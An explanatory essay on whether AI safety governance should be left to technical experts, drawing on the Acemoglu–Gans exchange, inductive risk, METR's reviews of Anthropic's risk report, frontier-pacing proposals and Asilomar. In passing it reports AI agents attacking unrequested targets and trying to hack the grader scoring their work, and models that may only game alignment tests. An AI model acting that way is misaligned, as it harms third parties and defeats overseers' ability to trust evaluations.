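# Whether AI Safety Governance Can Be Left to Technical Experts

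## The argument, and who decides about AI today

AI safety governance is the set of rules and bodies that decide which AI systems companies may build and release, and on what conditions. It differs from safeguards engineering, the technical work that makes a system less likely to cause harm. Engineers train the system to refuse dangerous requests, test it before release, monitor it in use and restrict what people may do with it. They understand these systems better than almost anyone else, so there is an obvious case for leaving governance to them as well.

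Some economists and philosophers reject that case. An AI system can pass every test its engineers set and still enrich either a few people or many, and it can be controlled by a company, a state or the public. These critics argue that who benefits and who has control are political questions, and that leaving them to specialists is technocracy, or rule by experts. They object to delegation, which means giving a decision to a body that voters cannot remove, rather than just asking experts for advice. One such body is an independent agency, a public body that has legal powers but is not directed from day to day by elected politicians.

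A hypothetical country has 100,000 customer-service workers. Each produces $60,000 a year and earns $36,000, so the labour share, the fraction of the income from their work that goes to them, is 60%. A company now offers a model that can do most customer-service work and raises output per worker by 20%, to $72,000. If all the workers keep their jobs, the industry's yearly output rises from $6 billion to $7.2 billion. The country has to decide whether to allow the model. Someone also has to decide who gets the extra $1.2 billion, or leave that to whoever has more bargaining power.

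### The premises

The argument against leaving such decisions to technical experts has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI will change who earns what and who holds power.
2. Technical safety work settles neither of these things.
3. Choices about incomes and power are contested matters of value, on which people can disagree even when they accept the same facts.
4. In a democracy, contested choices of this kind belong to institutions that answer to the public.
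5. Therefore the choices about AI that shape incomes and power belong to those institutions. Technical experts may advise on them but should not make them.

Writers with quite different worries accept that AI will shift income and power. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson argues that productivity gains may come with a concentration of global power that weakens political institutions, and he wants societies to respond by reinforcing the local foundations of those institutions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), from the side of the field most concerned with disasters, warned that control of AI by a few could bring "the most severe economic and power inequality in human history". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgements of 272 experts, lists the centralisation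 of power and unfair distribution of benefits as one risk, and inequality and worse jobs as another.

The measured effects are narrower than these forecasts and lists. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites research by Demirci and colleagues, which found that job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators did. Those figures describe online freelance markets, where a client can stop hiring without dismissing anyone, and they don't show what happens to pay across an economy. Still, the premise is only that the distribution will change. Someone who expects new jobs to replace the old ones can accept it, since the new jobs may go to different people, in different places, at different wages.

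Technical safety work does not determine who receives the gains from AI, as the customer-service case shows. Even if the model never leaks a customer's data and never gives dangerous advice, the $1.2 billion could go to the workers, to their employers, to the company that sells the model or to customers through lower prices. Nothing in the test results favours one of these over another. However, a safety measure can itself shift power. If a government restricts a risky model to a handful of vetted firms, it may prevent an accident, but it also gives those firms an advantage over everyone else.

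The way AI systems work supports the claim about values. The economist Maximilian Kasy, discussing an earlier form of the argument in *Democratic control of the means of prediction* (2022), pointed out that an AI system optimises a reward using data. Somebody defines the reward, somebody owns the data and somebody runs the optimisation. Kasy wanted democratic control over all three. One can accept his description without accepting his remedy, because the fact that a person chose the reward does not show that a parliament would have chosen better.

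Most of the dispute is about the last premise. Institutions can answer to the public in many ways, so the premise does not require a referendum on every model. It rests on legitimacy, which means that people have reason to accept a decision even when they dislike the result. A customer-service worker who loses pay because of a law can campaign against the legislators who passed it, but she has no comparable recourse if she loses the same pay because of a software company's decision. The conclusion covers only choices that shape incomes and power, so it gives no reason to put the design of a cybersecurity test to a vote.

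### Acemoglu's version and the case for the experts

The best-known recent statement comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a Nobel laureate. In October 2026 he posted seven daily questions about AI on Twitter, and Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied to all of them. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects the questions and replies.

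Acemoglu starts from two claims that people in the industry often make together. They say that AI will transform jobs, inequality, science and politics, and that a technology so important and so risky should be left to experts. He finds these claims hard to reconcile in a democratic society, because if AI will shape a society's future, its democratic institutions should decide AI's direction. He uses "technocracy" broadly enough to include some regulators, so moving the decision from a company's engineers to a government's would not necessarily satisfy him.

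Importance alone is not enough to support that conclusion. Interest rates matter to every household with a mortgage, yet many democracies let an independent central bank set them. Acemoglu's argument also depends on the claim that choices about AI's direction are contested choices about what people want, and the opposing case is stronger the more it weakens that claim. He presents the opposing case in four parts and says he finds much of it unconvincing.

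One part of the argument is that polarisation has damaged democratic decision-making. Acemoglu replies that societies can overcome polarisation and that big decisions sometimes bring them together. He takes the problem seriously, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, quotes him on the "tendency to escalate everything". But a government that has to act this year can take little assurance from something that happens only sometimes. A better defence lowers the standard that democracy has to meet. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, an essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes real democracy as a struggle over power and resources, which under the right conditions stays peaceful and produces some fairness and some good policy. On that view, bitter argument over who gets the $1.2 billion is ordinary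 politics and doesn't show that politicians should stay out of it.

Another part of the argument is that AI is too complex for most citizens to contribute much. As Acemoglu states it, this objection extends even to the question of what people want from AI, where it is weakest. Few voters could say whether a test for cyberattack skills is sound, but the customer-service workers do not need to know how a model works to know whether they would prefer a shorter week to a higher wage. A version of the objection that is harder to answer is that people cannot form a sensible preference without knowing what they would give up under each option. The evidence on that comes from public consultations and from citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) would let such an assembly set the pace of development itself.

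Defenders of the experts also argue that competition between laboratories, and perhaps between the United States and China, pushes AI in a socially beneficial direction. Competition does keep prices down and quality up, and a company whose customer-service model insults callers will lose business. But it works badly when the benefit goes to people other than the customer. Hazra and colleagues give the example of watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or images as machine-made. Everyone might be better off if all companies used them, but a company that adds them alone risks making its product less attractive than its rivals'. The same problem applies to pay. The buyer of a customer-service model is the employer, so competition among sellers gives the employer a cheaper model but gives the sellers no reason to care what the employer then does about wages.

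The remaining part of the argument is that today's AI leaders are enlightened and ethical enough for the public to trust them broadly, within the limits that competition sets. At least one of those leaders says he does not ask for that trust. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that AI must "be governed by legitimate democratic processes", a theme he described as constant in his essays. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) objected that nobody had voted for a project to replace people with machines and that nobody would. The first point is a fact about how companies started the project, and the second is a prediction that a vote could prove wrong. Whether either man is sincere matters little, because the premise about democratic institutions concerns the public's ability to remove those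 in charge. Even an enlightened executive may be succeeded by a less enlightened one whom the public cannot remove.

AI leaders' interests further complicate the appeal to character. In an article that Gans quotes, Acemoglu asked "Which humans? Whose objectives?" about AI systems that act against human objectives. He answered that AI leaders, whose wealth and political influence have grown enormously, have interests rather different from those of American workers or people in poor countries.

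Gans thinks this is a good question. Acemoglu's opening post asked whether the danger is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". In his reply, Gans argues that with machine learning a human always chooses the objective, the measure of success that training pushes a model towards. He concludes that people in the laboratories impose their choices on the AI and, through it, on everyone who uses it, sometimes without the users noticing. He mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for its models without anything like a public convention.

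Gans disagrees with Acemoglu about the remedy. Acemoglu would restrict AI to safe domains and treat it more like an engineered pathogen than a general-purpose tool. Gans objects that this would stop experimentation or limit it to a few, and that most people would never have used AI if governments had done this from the start. He would rather deal with harms after they appear, as societies have learned to do with people "with all their distortions". He adds that he is biased, since his own start-up would probably be among the banned uses.

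His objection shows that strict safety rules can themselves concentrate power, and anyone who wants the public to decide has to take that seriously. His comparison with people supports his case less, because societies manage people's failings through courts, licences and criminal law, which legislatures write. Waiting for harm before acting also works better for some harms than for others. A company can often correct a faulty model within weeks, but if an employer closes a call centre because it relied on that model, the call centre may never reopen.

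### Whether "safety" should cover wages and power

Acemoglu's posts restate a position that he and others had been building for years. *How AI Fails Us*, which he wrote with six others in December 2021, criticised the dominant vision of AI as autonomous systems that outperform people in more and more fields. It argued that this vision tends to concentrate power, resources and decisions in "an engineering elite" (Siddarth et al., 2021). Siddarth and colleagues mainly addressed insiders, asking researchers and funders to move away from centralised general intelligence and towards tools that help people cooperate, with Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project as models. By October 2022 the emphasis had shifted to control. Kasy summarised Acemoglu's case at that time: technical progress creates winners and losers, its direction depends on social decisions, and only democratic control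 will make those decisions broadly beneficial.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, brought the dispute into AI safety with *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in the journal *Science*. Britain was then putting £100 million into a new task force on AI models and preparing an international safety summit. Lazar and Nelson judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical" one, which studies an AI system together with the people and organisations around it. Lazar later argued that somebody has to define "safety", and that a good definition needs both deep technical work and an equally serious understanding of incentives and power. He was speaking at a workshop that Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported on.

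Hazra and colleagues went further in 2025 and argued that AI safety should include the future of work. They want governments to expand unemployment insurance and retraining, and companies to disclose their training data and pay royalties to the people whose work it contains. They also want workers to have an equal voice with AI makers in policy, to guard against regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over the bodies meant to regulate it.

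Others would define "safety" narrowly, and Hazra and colleagues report two such views. One is that safety research should deal only with catastrophes, because the stakes there are highest. The other is that labour-market policy dates too quickly to be useful, and that developers should build systems that keep people in control. Hazra and colleagues answer the first view with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a rogue AI, and an accumulative one, in which economic and social structures erode until they fail. If erosion can end in catastrophe, even a narrow definition has to include some questions about work and wages. The strength of this reply depends on the evidence for the erosion, which in 2025 consisted largely of analogy and early labour-market data.

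Some people who care about wages and power also criticize a wide definition. Many applauded when Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, said in November 2023 that AI risk included threats to individuals, communities and institutions. But Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, observed that her speech still based policy on "safe AI".

Those who want to widen the definition of "safety" tend to overlook a practical consequence. Safety teams and safety agencies hire people who can test models. If "safety" comes to include wages, those same people may have to decide who gets the $1.2 billion, and a campaign against technocracy will have given technical experts more power. Lazar and Nelson could answer that they also want safety teams and agencies to hire different people. A narrow definition avoids the problem only if some other body actually takes up the questions it leaves out.

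### Who decides now

No body in the United States has clearly taken them up. The company that trains a model decides whether to release it. The leading developers guide that decision with safety frameworks, documents in which a company names the dangerous capabilities it will watch for, sets a threshold for each, and commits to safeguards once a model crosses it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The company writes the thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them, and can revise the document. OpenAI's April 2025 version tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition keeps developers on a beneficial course.

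Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, examine AI companies' models and risk reports by agreement with the companies. Their criticism can embarrass a developer, but they have no legal power to stop a release.

State law adds duties that a company cannot waive. Congress has passed none of the bills before it, but three states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million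 for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

These are duties to disclose, report and submit to audits. None requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model, and none sets wages, taxes gains or limits who may own a frontier company. California's law comes closest to addressing ownership, with a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, that would give researchers some computing power that no AI company owns. Its whistleblower protection also gives employees slightly more power, but only to speak about safety.

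SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover mass job losses. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The workers in the hypothetical country earn a total of $3.6 billion a year. If the model wiped out all of those earnings, the loss would not count, because wages are not property and layoffs spread over several years are not a single incident. The definition does include the danger of a model evading the control of its developer or user, but the law has no corresponding category for the public's control over the developer.

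Under rules like these, the company offering the customer-service model would publish its framework and test the model for weapons and cyberattack skills, and the model would very probably pass. Each employer that then bought the model would decide how many people to keep and what to pay them.

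## Separating the factual part of a safety decision from the value part

Before the hypothetical country considers wages, it has to decide whether the customer-service model is safe enough to admit. That decision depends on two factual questions, how often the model will fail and how much damage a failure will do, and on a value judgement about how much damage the country should risk for higher output. The factual and value parts can't be fully separated, because some of the facts can't be measured and value judgements affect the measurements that people do make. If they could be, engineers could make the measurements and the country could decide how much risk to accept, which would settle most of the dispute about technocracy.

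### Questions that science cannot answer

The physicist Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre, from 1955 to 1973. In *Science and trans-science*, Weinberg (1972) used the term "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was the effect of low-level radiation on mutation rates. A dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the rate of spontaneous mutation in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 0.15 roentgens should raise the rate by 0.5%. An experimenter would need about 8 billion mice to confirm that increase with 95% confidence, which makes the experiment impractical.

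Weinberg used the same word for questions about societies, which vary too much to follow firm laws, and for questions of value, such as which research deserves money. A letter to the journal that had published his essay, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that his examples mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The difference matters because a government can pay for research and wait when an answer is merely missing, but waiting only postpones the choice if no research will ever supply one.

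Weinberg thought that scientists should play a different role in policy when the issue is trans-scientific. But politicians and the public still look to them for a scientific answer, and scientists give different ones. In *Disputes Between Experts*, the sociologist Allan Mazur described such disagreements as a major source of confusion for policymakers.

AI safety has questions of both kinds. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, but training may have taught the models only to do well on the tests. Better methods could fix this measurement problem. Estimating the yearly probability of a catastrophe that has never happened is closer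 to the case of the mice, because nobody can run the world a thousand times and count how often the catastrophe occurs.

Weinberg's later essay *Science and Its Limits* suggests a way for regulators to act without an answer. Where a hazard also occurs in nature, as radiation does, they could ignore any man-made exposure smaller than the natural background. This gives regulators a usable number, but it depends on a judgement that people should accept as much exposure from a company as they already get from nature. The rule doesn't help with AI because AI failures have no natural background level.

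### How much evidence is enough

In a 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that values matter whenever a scientist accepts a hypothesis, even one about something measurable. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's example was that we need much better evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

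In philosophy, the argument from inductive risk concerns the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. An evaluator deciding whether the customer-service model is safe may pass a dangerous model or block a harmless one. A stricter pass mark makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Callers would suffer most from a dangerous model, while employers and the seller would lose most from an unnecessary ban, so whoever sets the pass mark is weighing some people's interests against others'.

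Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people act on it. He used the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child and a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey need different levels of assurance, so no single verdict of "safe" can serve them both, but they can both use the same probability. If Jeffrey was right, experts can supply estimates without making value judgements, and the people's representatives can supply the values.

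Rudner had already considered this solution and objected that "the probability is 2%" is itself a hypothesis that a scientist must accept on imperfect evidence. Jeffrey can fairly reply that a person may be 2% confident of something without first accepting a theory about her own confidence. But this reply works better for one person's beliefs than for a figure that a team has to estimate from data.

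In 2000, the philosopher Heather Douglas used studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, to show that the two parts are hard to separate. Pathologists counting tumours on slides of rats' livers classified some of the same slides differently. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does. Either policy will sometimes be wrong, and the two kinds of error harm different people. Any probability calculated from the counts depends on which policy the pathologists chose.

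The same thing could happen with the customer-service model. Suppose the evaluators simulate 200 years of its use. One simulated year has a clear serious failure, three more probably have one, and another six are borderline. Counting only the clear case gives a yearly probability of 0.5%. Including the probable cases raises it to 2%, and including the borderline ones as well raises it to 5%. An evaluator who publishes only one of these figures has decided for the public which cases to count.

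So Jeffrey was wrong if he meant that experts can keep values out of their work entirely. His advice is still good, because other people can see from a published range, but not from a verdict, how much depends on the doubtful cases. Cotra similarly wants evaluators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that outside scientists can form their own views instead of trusting the evaluators. She accepts that companies' trade secrets will keep the evidence incomplete.

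### The break-even calculation

With a probability in hand, the country still has to decide what to do. The simplest method compares the yearly gain from the model with the yearly loss it should expect. If the gain is *B*, the cost of a serious failure is *L* and the yearly probability of one is *p*, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, and admitting the model pays as long as that is smaller than *B*. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

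*p*\* = *B* / *L*

If a serious failure would cost $20 billion and the yearly gain is $1.2 billion, the break-even probability of failure is 1.2 / 20, or 6% a year. The evaluators' best estimate is 2%, with a range from 0.5% to 5%. Even at 5%, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, less than the gain, so the country can admit the model without settling which estimate is right.

Suppose half of the gain goes to owners abroad, and the country decides to count only the half that stays at home. The failure would still cost it $20 billion, so break-even falls to 0.6 / 20, or 3%, which is inside the evaluators' range.

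| Gain counted | Break-even | Net result at 0.5% | Net result at 2% | Net result at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All $1.2 billion | 6% | +$1.1 billion | +$0.8 billion | +$0.2 billion |
| Half, $0.6 billion | 3% | +$0.5 billion | +$0.2 billion | −$0.4 billion |

A government that trusts the 2% estimate and cares only about averages would still admit the model, but one that wants to be confident of a net gain would refuse it or demand more safeguards first. A choice about whose gains count has made an easy safety decision hard, although the model and the engineers' measurements have not changed.

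The fall in break-even from 6% to 3% has also changed what the engineers should do next. When it was 6%, no result within their range could have altered the decision, so more testing would have wasted money. Now a study showing that the true figure is 5% would save the country $400 million a year.

The country could also take a position in between. If it values a dollar that goes abroad at two thirds of a dollar at home or more, break-even is at least 5% and the whole range is acceptable again. Attitudes to disaster also affect the break-even. If a country counts every gain in full but treats a dollar lost in a catastrophe as 1.5 times as bad as an ordinary dollar lost, its break-even is 4%. Engineers have no expertise in choosing these weights. The $20 billion probably includes another such weight, since any serious estimate of damage has to put a figure on injuries and deaths.

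The division of the $1.2 billion matters to the safety decision because it affects how much risk is worth taking. How the country might actually divide the money is a separate problem.

### What a rating of "low" leaves open

Real AI risk assessments seldom contain numbers usable in such a calculation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to July 15, grades its claims in words such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, as low. The previous report, in February, rated it very low.

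METR reviewed the claim in October, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

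All of that is about facts, and it matters to anyone who relies on the rating. If the risk is low because the models are weak, the rating will stop being accurate as the models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This is partly a judgement about inductive risk, because how much confidence is adequate depends on the consequences of being wrong. The same evidence might be adequate for a model that answers calls but inadequate for one that helps to design its own successors. METR's criticism is persuasive because the possible harm is so large that most people would want strong evidence before running the risk. The criticism therefore depends on that preference as well as on METR's technical knowledge.

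Whether a risk is "low" similarly depends on what it is weighed against. A 2% yearly chance of a $20 billion failure is low enough for the customer-service model, which brings in $1.2 billion, but it is twice the break-even level for a model that brings in $200 million. A company that reports a "low" risk without giving a number has combined an estimate with a judgement about what is tolerable, and readers cannot separate the two. Companies can fairly object that nobody knows enough to give a precise number, but a wide range would be just as honest as a word and far more useful.

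Thresholds raise the same difficulty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a warning should come before the danger. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a question of fact, and METR could challenge Anthropic on it. But Anthropic chose where to set the threshold, and its *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

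"Misalignment" also needs a target, because a system has to be misaligned with something. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that engineers cannot align a system unless someone chooses whose values it will follow. He distinguished between aligning it with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, and aligning it with a set of moral values. These often conflict. For example, a caller may want to cancel a subscription when the company has told its customer-service model to talk callers out of cancelling. If the model keeps her on the line for twenty minutes, it is aligned with the company's instructions but badly aligned with her interests. Engineers can test for either kind of alignment, but they have to know which one to measure.

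Gabriel looked for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than trying to find the one true morality and program it in. These could be principles that most cultures already share, principles that people would choose without knowing their own place in society, or principles chosen by a fair vote. Somebody has to run the procedure in each case. Some developers have asked members of the public to help write their models' rules.

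The choice of values matters less for the worst dangers. Almost everyone, whatever their values, would object to an AI system that seized power, so engineers can work to prevent that without a public debate. The more ordinary the task, the more the choice of values matters, and ordinary tasks make up nearly all of what models do.

### The proposals to set a pace

In September 2026, the debate over how much risk to take turned to how fast AI should advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI. He also pointed to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring their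 work. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, having companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded favourably. That same month, he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

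Amodei's case depends on his claim that an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, would greatly reduce the danger. Researchers can dispute that claim with evidence. But Amodei acknowledges that delay would also do harm. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about both the risk and the cures, slower progress would make everyone else safer, but some people who are ill today would die before a cure arrived. Knowing how to align a model doesn't give anyone special authority to decide whether to make that trade. Amodei says that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation.

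A pace needs a measure. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a text of *N* tokens is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

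loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*, and perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

A week later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a policy based on this measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin noted that the proposal does not specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for violations.

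#### The yardstick

On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards teach the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

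The evidence so far supports him. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their perplexity scores hard to compare. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity highly useful as one measure among several.

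Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a perplexity cap would not cover. Among models whose parameters anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as scores at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, particularly since a cap would give companies a strong reason to put more effort into other methods.

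More data can settle most of this. If perplexity predicts capability poorly, both companies should stop using it, regardless of their views on the right pace. But the choice of measure still favors one company, because a limit on pretraining is less restrictive for whichever company gains more from reinforcement learning.

#### The limit, and who sets it

A better measure cannot show how far AI should be allowed to exceed human ability. OpenAI makes part of the question factual by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Researchers can test how often monitors catch bad behaviour, but they cannot test what rate is high enough, because that depends on the harm from the cases the monitors miss and on the benefits people would give up by waiting. Ivanov's estimate leaves a similar choice, since someone who fears losing control of AI within a year may think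 half speed is far too fast, while a patient waiting for a cure may think it is far too slow.

Proposals for who should set the limit have been vague or have changed. In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, each laboratory would commit itself to the common limits. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they do not name a body that could decide for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to letting the industry write its own rules. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of Amodei's September plan would benefit Anthropic.

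In November, Amodei (2026) moved towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines five principles for a law, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law would answer much of Karpf's complaint about self-regulation, since legislators could reject the outline or make it stricter, but the company would still have chosen the topics legislators started with.

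### Asilomar

Biologists once chose the topics in the same way. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed on stricter containment for more hazardous experiments and ruled out the most dangerous ones for the time being. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976.

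The organisers confined the agenda to the safety of the research. They left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. They also left out ownership, although Stanford University had applied for a patent on the basic technique three months earlier.

Berg defended this choice for decades. He held that the other issues could wait until they were close enough to assess, and in 2008 he wrote in *Nature* that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since then had endangered public health. He also warned that scientists at public institutions needed to work with the public early, because it would be too late once companies dominated the research, as they already do in AI.

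Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists at Asilomar had made public policy, and in private. Forty years later Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha developed his complaint in *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on gene editing. They argued that the scientists had narrowed a broad public question to the risks they knew how to manage, and that the neglected questions came back later, for example in the long conflicts over genetically modified crops.

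The safety record supports Berg's view of the hazards, although the experiments may have been less dangerous than anyone feared, in which case the rules contributed less to that record. It does not address Kennedy's objection, which was about who had made the decision and what they had left out.

Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that the public could have taken part without hindering the science much. When Harvard planned a recombinant DNA laboratory there in 1976, the city council paused the work and appointed a board of residents from outside the field to examine it. After hearing experts on both sides for months, the board recommended that the research go ahead with some safeguards beyond the national guidelines, and the city wrote those conditions into law.

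## Tests for handing a decision to experts

The Cambridge residents heard the experts, and the city council then made the decision. By contrast, governments with an independent central bank let experts set interest rates. Politicians may complain about the rates, but they cannot easily remove the officials who set them. The hypothetical country could likewise give an agency of specialists the power to admit or refuse the customer-service model. Economists and political theorists have proposed several tests for when that is wise.

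### Whom the decision-maker has to impress

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, a 2007 paper by the economists Alesina and Tabellini, models the choice between an independent official and an elected politician. In the model, the two differ only in whom they have to impress, not in intelligence or public spirit.

The result of a policy is

*y* = *θ* + *a*

where *θ* is the ability of the person in charge and *a* is the effort that person makes. Ability follows a normal distribution with mean *θ̄* and standard deviation *σ*. People choose their effort before they find out how good they are at the job, and outsiders see only the result, so they cannot tell talent from hard work. Suppose effort costs *a*²/2, which makes each extra unit dearer than the last.

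The official wants colleagues and future employers to think she is talented. They subtract the effort they expect, *a*ᵉ, from the result, *y*, and attribute the rest to talent, so her reward is *y* − *a*ᵉ. Each extra unit of effort adds one unit of apparent talent, so she works until the burden of another unit would exceed 1, which happens at *a* = 1. Observers expect exactly that much effort and therefore judge her talent correctly, but if she worked less, she would look less talented than she is.

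The politician wants to win the next election. Voters keep her if the result is at least as good as they would expect from an average replacement, *θ̄* + *a*ᵉ, and she gains nothing by beating that threshold handsomely. Extra effort helps her only if the result would otherwise have fallen just short. The chance of that depends on the height of the bell curve at its centre, so with the value of office also set to 1 her effort is

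*a* = 1 / (*σ*√(2π))

If ability varies widely, with *σ* = 1, the politician's effort is 0.40, well below the official's 1, because whether she passes the threshold depends mostly on the ability she happens to have, and effort changes little. If almost anyone could do the job equally well, with *σ* = 0.25, her effort rises to 1.60, because a little more effort can decide the election. The official's effort is 1 in both cases, so greater uncertainty about ability favours the official.

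The figure of 1.60 is useful only as a comparison. That much effort would cost the politician about 1.27, while an even chance of winning an office worth 1 is worth only 0.5, so she would do better to make no effort and lose. Alesina and Tabellini avoid this problem by assuming that the job is always worth having. If effort costs three times as much, the assumption holds at *σ* = 0.25. The official's effort is then 0.33 and the politician's 0.53, so the politician still works 60% harder.

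"Bureaucrats or Politicians?" by Alesina and Tabellini assumes that ability typically varies widely in difficult tasks, and concludes that unelected officials suit those tasks better than politicians do. The case is stronger for technical work, because an official's peers can judge it and most voters can't. Designing a test for an AI model's cyberattack skills is a good example of such work.

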